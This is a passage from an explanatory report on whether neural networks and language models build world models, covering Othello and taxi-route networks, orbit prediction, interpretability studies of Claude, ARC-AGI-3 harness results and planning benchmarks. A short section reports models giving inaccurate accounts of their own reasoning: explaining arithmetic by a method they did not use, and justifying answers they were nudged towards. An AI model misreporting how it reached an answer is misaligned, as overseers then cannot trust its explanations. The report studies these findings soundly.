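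*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with a hidden model of both the rules and the board. The evidence is much better for the board than for the rules. Many local rules can together produce a correct board, and the interventions show that the network uses it. But rules that each cover a few squares are at most fragments of a transition model. On the functional reading, the network has a model of the current position, which it revises as the game goes on, but it doesn't have a single model of how a move changes the position.

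### Two histories, one position

A program can predict legal moves almost perfectly without keeping track of the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because most positions have no full column.

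They therefore proposed two measures that look further ahead. A smaller version of their game, with three columns that hold two discs each, shows how the measures work. A history is a list of the columns played so far.

| Two histories | Continuation | After the first history | After the second history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1, 2" and "2, 1", which end in the same position | 3, 3 | Legal | Legal |
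| | 1, 1 | Illegal | Illegal |
| "1, 2" and "1, 3", which end in different positions | Any single move | Legal | Legal |
| | 3, 3 | Legal | Illegal |
| | 2, 2 | Illegal | Legal |

*Compression* checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same position. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each of its moves a probability above 1 per cent. A pair of histories scores 1 if the allowed continuations match and 0 if they don't. *Distinction* checks whether the network allows different continuations after histories that end in different positions. For example, eleven continuations are legal after "1, 2" but not after "1, 3", if each is cut off at the first move that is illegal after "1, 3". If the network allows eight of these after "1, 2" but not after "1, 3", its recall is 8/11, or about 0.73.

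The program that names columns at random allows any sequence of moves after any history. It therefore gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction, so neither measure is sufficient alone. Checking only the next move would not reveal the problem, because every column is a legal next move after both "1, 2" and "1, 3".

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start and a destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" and "southwest". The researchers took the starts and destinations from records of real taxi rides and generated the routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

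The networks did very well at first. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of examples. Given new pairs of starts and destinations, the network trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination.

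| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

With no detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the rate to 69 per cent for the network trained on shortest paths. Replacing three-quarters of turns with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability cut even the random-walk network's rate to 51 per cent.

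The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes, using a program that kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one fitted. The random-walk network's map still had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Random mistakes alone therefore did not explain the network's map, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true one.

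The two measures gave different results for two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and the other on championship games. The network trained on random games did well on both measures and played nearly perfect games despite forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately. Random games and random walks give a network examples of what happens after strange moves, which are rare in expert games and direct routes. MuZero's predictions were similarly worst for moves it seldom made.

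Networks that score well can still make errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for legal sequences after which networks trained on a board game would produce an illegal move, and found some for every training method it tried. It also found that the board states read by probes seemed mostly independent of the moves the networks produced. That is a good reason not to rely on probes alone, but it doesn't undermine the Othello interventions, in which changing the represented board did change the moves.

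### The map inside the taxi network

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas re-examined the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and came to a very different conclusion about its map. They found a pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from these patterns at least nine times out of ten.

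To test whether the network used the patterns, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of the two, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the right move for the other intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when they used the patterns of random intersections.

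The network has also learned an imperfect transition model of how the intersections connect. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the pattern that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets. A separate "goal compass" represents the direction of the destination and favours legal moves towards it. Without the compass, the network still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

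The routes implied a strange map because the network has to fit thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, which makes their patterns overlap. The angle between an intersection's pattern and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so when one pattern is fully active, its neighbour's also registers at roughly two-thirds strength. If the signal for the true position weakens and noise increases, the wrong intersection can become more active, and the network may choose a turn that exists only at that intersection.

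This happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. The rides used to draw the map were typically 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 in training. Forced detours also send the taxi away from its goal along unusual routes. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. Its record of recent positions can also help it recover its position.

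Beckmann and colleagues also explain why the network failed the compression measure. They examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network represented the correct intersection after both histories. The failures came later, as the ride continued into unfamiliar conditions. When they kept the histories but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while the network still represented the correct intersection at the end of nearly every history. For this network, low compression scores mostly reflected difficult rides rather than a failure to recognise that two histories had led to the same place.

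The 2024 study was right that the network is fragile, but the network's behaviour was not good evidence that its map was incoherent. The map also doesn't guarantee good driving. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, success with detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so losing its place explains only part of the network's trouble with detours.

In the networks trained on the two kinds of shortest path, only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections passed the same nine-out-of-ten standard, and the streets were much harder to recover. The earlier probes had done better on average, perhaps because rides pass through some intersections far more often than others. Both networks still had a working goal compass. They seem to have learned an incomplete model, made up of this compass and parts of a map, which is enough for ordinary rides but not for detours.

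Driving can also improve without a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that making the network deeper helped a lot on the taxi task. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a network with as many layers as the original, but much narrower, completed 78 per cent of rides with detours. Its map was about as good, but it lost track of its position less often. Training it to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn made the streets easier to recover, as one would expect, since the streets determine which intersection follows a move.

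The random-walk network only partly meets the functional reading's conditions. It updates the taxi's position and uses its map for new pairs of starts and destinations, but the streets are fixed in its weights, so it would presumably need retraining if the city closed one. Beckmann and colleagues also do not describe it searching the map for a route. Favouring legal moves towards the destination is more like the rule that led Davidsson's Reactor into a dead end than like the plan robot's search.

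Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world: its inner structure matches the streets, and it uses that match. Ekdahl could accept both and still call the map a description, because the network was trained only on labels that happened to come from streets.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be without knowing why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

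F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems other than orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time.

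They then trained the same network a little further, this time to give the force on each planet. If it already represented masses and distances in order to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn how to combine them. Its forces were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers next trained it to give the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to

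cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)).

This formula doesn't contain the distance, so doubling a planet's distance from the sun would leave the force unchanged, when it should fall to a quarter. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the right law in every sample.

The network can therefore predict an orbit without having learned a law of gravity that it can apply elsewhere. In this report's terms, it looks more like a collection of descriptions that work for orbits than a model of what moves the planets. But its failure to learn forces from further training doesn't explain what went wrong, and part of the explanation turned out to be mundane.

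### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the trouble to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own label. Before training, two neighbouring labels were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network's labels and found that it had recovered the order of the intervals only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The force depends on distance, which the network could hardly calculate from such a poor map of space.

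They found that fewer labels would help, and that ordinary numbers worked better still. But with them, small errors build up as the network feeds its predictions back into itself, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the network to handle such errors.

With these changes the network predicted well, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network was given, and used linear probes to look for the dimensions of the ellipse and the force. The figures are the share of the variation that the probes could recover.

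| Past positions available | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. With only two positions, it can't see enough of the curve. But two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction, and gravity supplies the change. Approximately,

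next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where gravity accelerates it towards the sun at a rate of 1. The time step is 0.2, its previous position was (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). The formula gives

2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.980, 0.199),

which is correct to three decimal places. Acceleration is just force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that predicts the next position precisely from two earlier ones has little choice but to compute something equivalent to the force. This makes the result less mysterious, and it explains why seeing less of the past can produce a more useful model.

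Both networks have learned more than a list of positions. The one with the long history has a coherent model of the orbit's shape, which Liu and colleagues call Keplerian. It predicts better over long stretches because it is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy does not particularly favor a network that uses forces. If something knocked the planet off course, the positions from before the knock should distort the predictions of a network that fits one ellipse to all of them, while a network that uses forces would need only two new positions. Liu and colleagues likewise expect models based on forces to work better in unfamiliar cases, but they present this as speculation.

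Their experiment is simpler than the 2025 one, with a single time step and idealised orbits around a fixed sun. It also relies only on probes, so it doesn't show whether the network would use the force in a new task.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello networks on small sets of examples in which they had randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should have given the same label to two sequences of moves that led to the same position. A transformer already trained on the game did so about 70 per cent of the time, no more often than an untrained one. It was also more likely than the untrained one to give different positions the same label, especially if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers instead retrained networks to report the board, the networks often reported a wrong board that still had the same legal moves as the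 real one.

Poor labels for space can't explain this, because Othello has only 60 squares to label and other networks had learned how those squares fit together. Vafa and colleagues think the networks recover only as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves. But the random-walk taxi network also had similar activity patterns for intersections with the same legal moves, and it could still distinguish them. Retraining may build on whatever is easiest to use in a network's activity, even if that activity also contains a more complete representation of the board. Butz and Hoffmann's program had a similar problem when it stored what the lever led to but chose actions by their old scores.

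## Large language models

A *large language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a far bigger transformer than the Othello and taxi networks. A company first trains it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. No board or street map covers everything people write about, so researchers either study a narrow task in which they would recognise a plan, or test the model in an unfamiliar setting.

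### What a language model can revise

Suppose someone describes the office floor with the two delivery robots to a chatbot, asks for a route to the accounts office, and then mentions that builders have closed the western half of the southern corridor. If the chatbot replies with a different route that works, it has revised something in its *context*, meaning the text so far and the internal activity that the network computes from it. The network's weights stay the same for the whole conversation, so in a new conversation the chatbot has no information about the closure or the floor.

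A language model stores general facts in its weights, as the taxi network stored its streets, and its developers have to retrain it to change those facts. Chatbots that remember a user from one week to the next mostly do so by saving notes and putting them back into the context. The functional reading requires a structure that the system can revise but sets no minimum duration for the revision, so a change in the context is enough.

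Planning can also happen either in the text a model writes or in the computation that produces each token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each new token then depends on what they have already written. But every token also takes a good deal of computation, and a plan could exist there without leaving any trace in the text.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A program that writes one token at a time could improvise its rhymes, writing a sensible line and looking near the end for a word that fits the meaning and rhymes. Or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

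In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, to improvise when writing rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, so they treated its results as hypotheses and tested them by changing the activity in Claude itself.

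The model represented candidates for the line's last word before it began writing the line. At the line-break token, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, the model wrote a new line that ended in "green". The same change had no effect at any other position they tried.

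They repeated this with "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem that began with grey clouds and falling rain, planting "green" produced the line "And all the world is wet and green", while planting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". The "rabbit" feature may therefore have represented the animal more than the word.

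This comes close to Rosen's equation, since each word depends on the words already written and on a forecast of how the line will end. But the forecast is unusually easy, because it concerns the model's own output and the model can make it come true.

A planned word is also much less than a floor plan. The jumping spider *Portia* may remember only where the right walkway starts, and Claude may similarly hold only a destination and rely on a well-practised skill to get there. Replacing "rabbit" with "green" resembles moving the accounts office, and Claude passes that test on its first attempt. But its training text must have contained many lines that end in "green", so it would already have had practice in writing towards that word.

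Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes improvises or their features missed some of its plans. They say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are its successes. The finding that models can plan rhymes still seems fairly robust. *What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler techniques on many other language models and found that altering their internal activity could also change the rhyme.

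### Unspoken words

The rhyme experiment shows the model using a stored word for one purpose, whereas the plan robot can use its floor plan for many. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that some of a language model's internal content is also available for many purposes.

They started from the idea that such content should be something the model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer ℓ of the network they calculated

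J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the first on the second. They averaged it over many positions in a thousand samples of text, so that what remained was the usual effect of a pattern of activity and not its effect in one particular sentence. Applying J(ℓ) to the model's current activity gives a ranked list of words that this activity would tend to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the *Jacobian lens*.

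Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the model's scores for "spider" and "ant", so that scores of, say, 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.1 and 0.9, and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

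Exchanging the answers directly worked only in later layers than exchanging the animals did, so the model seems to identify the animal first and its number of legs afterwards. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the pattern for "ant" already contains part of the pattern for "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

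In another experiment, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about France's capital, language and continent. The same replacement produced China's capital, language and continent. Several different computations therefore used the same item, which is the kind of reuse the functional reading requires. But the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved items that had barely appeared in the lens, especially numbers.

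The model uses this content for only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage with different tasks and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model.

| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
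| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether another language has slipped in | Yes, a French sentence | The same |

The model must use some other record of the language to keep writing Spanish. Its behavior is somewhat like that of the rats that pressed a lever out of habit and pulled a chain according to a plan, except that both kinds of control in the model depend on the same fact.

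Riegler's snake could not use what it sensed of a mouse through its coils to find the mouse's head. Claude also keeps some information where only one routine uses it, but it can make that information available on demand. When it continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and it answered 46. When they exchanged the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties, its answer changed to 65, but where it broke its lines did not change.

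The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, so it must miss a lot. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for content related to words, and one could object that this is why they found it. Their best answer to this objection comes from an experiment on questions like the one about spiders. They used a separate method to identify the unspoken step, then split its representation into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from indirectly altering the readable part.

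The study takes its title from *global workspace theory*, which holds that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory's version for the brain, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report was still changing while they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results demonstrate neither experience nor its absence. The results therefore support a model on the functional reading but don't change the case for one on the semantic reading.

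### Reasoning on the page

Some internal reasoning takes several steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 represented 21, then 42 and then 49 in successively later layers. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, such as 21, and continuing from there.

Gurnee and colleagues showed the difference by removing the ten strongest lens words at each position. The model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well as before, but it nearly always failed questions that required an intermediate step it did not write out. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, apparently because it did part of the work in the text instead of internally.

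A model's written reasoning can differ from its internal reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one set of features computed that the sum was near 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. *What's the plan?* mentions a related finding by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that models nudged towards a wrong answer frequently wrote explanations justifying it, so the answer must have influenced the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

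A language model's written plan is weak evidence of how it chose an answer if it could have produced that answer without the plan. The plan is much better evidence when the task is too long for the model to do internally and later steps depend on what it wrote earlier.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is such a task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of puzzle games that come without rules or a stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), the games use a 64-by-64 grid, and each new level combines the game's mechanics in a harder way. Twenty-five games are public. The official scores come from 55 others that ARC Prize doesn't release, so a developer can't simply train a model on their solutions.

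The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(human baseline ÷ player's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115 per cent, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it gets (20/40)² = 25 per cent for the level. If it takes 200, it gets 1 per cent. A very low score can therefore mean that a model hardly finished any levels, or that it finished some by blundering about.

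The best frontier model at the release of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored 0.50 per cent, according to ARC Prize's April rescoring. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

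Part of the early difficulty may have been in reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below half a per cent on ARC Prize's own test, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the copies weren't exact, and it is hard to say how much of the difficulty the text versions removed.

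Astra's two scores differ because of the *harness*, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's tools for managing the context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long.

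| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. The magazine had printed that comparison itself. The right figure for comparing companies' models is 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize also thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

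For the question of revision, the gap between the columns matters more than either score. OpenAI had investigated this gap with GPT-5.6 Sol, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

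OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. The weights were the same under both harnesses, so the improvement came from what the model could keep in its context. The model learned something about each game while playing it, and did much worse when the harness discarded that information. Neither comparison separates the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of condensing the history. Astra's score with no reasoning effort suggests that the history matters a great deal, since that setting presumably produces little hidden reasoning to preserve.

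Astra's notes give some idea of what it had learned. In one game it listed which spot on the grid turned a mechanism and which lengthened one, then wrote a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1. These notes could be explanations made up afterwards, like the one about carrying the 1. But under the Standard harness, the notes are most of the information the model has when it chooses its next move, so they probably affect its play.

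The clearest case comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It later added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Davidsson had to build the world model into his agent, whereas Astra wrote its own during the game and extended it as it met new mechanics. On the functional reading, this combination of model and tools easily qualifies as an anticipatory system, though the programs do some of the predicting and the language model may do less of it internally.

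Unlike an office, the games have fixed rules and no chance events, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. They also don't include a revaluation test. An experimenter could add one by telling the model, halfway through a level, that reaching a different square now wins, and checking whether its very next moves lead there.

### The same problem under other names

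Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has been much more sceptical about planning in language models. Its best-known test uses *Blocksworld*, a standard exercise in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block A is on block B, block C is beside them, and the goal is to put B on C. The hand has to take A off B, put A down, pick B up and stack it on C. Examples of such problems are common on the internet, so a model might solve them by recalling similar plans.

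The group therefore made a second version, *Mystery Blocksworld*, which has the same rules but misleading words. Taking a block off another becomes "feast", and putting it down becomes "succumb". The new words don't affect a program that searches for plans, because it uses only the rules. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the normal problems, but none solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. One would expect this result from a system that follows familiar descriptions.

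OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the normal problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It did far worse on problems with longer solutions. Familiar words therefore still made a large difference, but the model could no longer have been relying on them alone.

In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder planning problems of several kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known planning program. GPT-5 still solved fewer problems when the words were disguised, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models. These studies are older than the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so they can't show how well language models plan in late 2026.

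Kambhampati has argued that language models can suggest good plans but can't guarantee that they will work, so a separate program should check them. This is reasonable engineering advice even if language models keep improving. It is weaker as an objection to their having a model at all, since people also make planning mistakes and use checklists to catch them. The results on the disguised problems are harder to reconcile with having a model. A system that reasoned purely over the rules would do equally well with either set of words, and none of these language models did. But Luchins's volunteers also let familiar methods interfere with an easy problem, and nobody concluded that they had no understanding of the jars.

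### Are language models reactive?

Soto-Astorga and Letelier think that language models aren't anticipatory in Rosen's sense, however well they perform. One of their reasons is that a language model computes its future states from its past states, using parameters that are either fixed or adjusted by training. For them, this makes a system reactive.

Taken alone, this reason excludes too much. A system has to compute the prediction p(t + 1) in Rosen's equation from something it has now. If p(t + 1) = P(x(t)), the equation becomes

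x(t + 1) = F(x(t), P(x(t))),

which depends only on the present state and so has the same form as the equation for a reactive system. The heating controller that starts the boiler at five fits both equations. Whether a system anticipates must depend on what happens inside it, and in particular on whether some part of it works as a prediction.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that an organism differs from a falling rock because its choice of action depends on an internal process that has already run ahead of its surroundings. The present state alone doesn't distinguish them, since it determines the future of both. They deny that language models have such a process. In their view, a set of next-token probabilities only summarizes past correlations.

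That describes the output of a language model fairly well, but it doesn't rule out other processes inside the model. The model's representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and when the researchers removed it, the words leading up to the rhyme changed. An internal state thus anticipated a later word and affected the words before it. Astra's programs likewise predicted where the patrols would go before Astra moved. Speed mattered little in either case, because neither a poem nor a turn-based game continues until the next word or move is chosen, whereas a driver has to predict the bend before the car reaches it.

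A better argument that language models aren't anticipatory starts from what predictions are for. An organism's model helps keep it alive, and a prediction that fails to do that is a mistake by the organism's own standard. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and no result about rhymes or puzzle games suggests that it does. If self-maintenance is part of the definition, language models aren't anticipatory, but neither are the heating controller and the plan robot, and the definition is then more about life than about prediction.

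Soto-Astorga and Letelier also argue that a reactive system can only respond to its world, while an organism helps to make its own. A language model that plays a game changes what it will see next, because every move alters the grid. But the game's designer decided what there was to find, and the model doesn't depend on the grid as bacteria came to depend on the oxygen that other bacteria had released. They are right that this kind of dependence is missing, but a system can act on a prediction without it.

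### Do their words refer to anything?

Ekdahl and Searle argued that handling symbols by rule gives a computer no access to what the symbols mean. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed more specifically that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks, the octopus can't invent useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

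This prediction about behaviour has turned out to be poor, since a current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the chatbot was trained on a vast amount of text by people who did know about bears, and that the reader still supplies the meaning. The experiments with the Jacobian lens show that the pattern for "France" is connected to the patterns for its capital, language and continent, but an octopus with a good enough record of the messages could learn those connections too, so the experiments don't refute this reply. The evidence from the Othello network has the same limitation, because the network's internal board would fit any other game with the same structure.

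Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend the opposite view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They start from theories that appeal to function, like those of Dretske and Millikan. Language models have causal links to the world through the people who wrote their training text. Companies then train them further on human judgements of their answers. If the judges reward true answers, this training favours internal states because they track the facts, which gives those states the function of tracking them. Mollo and Millière think that predicting text may have the same effect in limited domains. They don't think a model needs a body or a camera, or that adding one would be enough.

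The argument for reference depends on what the judges reward. Someone who rates an answer about medieval trade can rarely check it, and may prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. Training would then favour states that track what people find convincing. Judges are more reliable on subjects they know, and a program can check some answers, for example by running code the model has written. So the case for reference is probably stronger for some words than for others, even within one language model.

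Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, and a language model that plays ARC-AGI-3 can also learn from the results of its actions. When Astra noted that a spot on the grid turned a mechanism, it could act on that spot and see whether the mechanism turned. If it didn't, the note was wrong, whatever anyone had written about such games before. The octopus could not check a message against the islands. Ekdahl could still say that the note means nothing to Astra, but he could no longer say that an engineer had supplied the note's interpretation in advance, because nobody at OpenAI had told the model what that spot would do.
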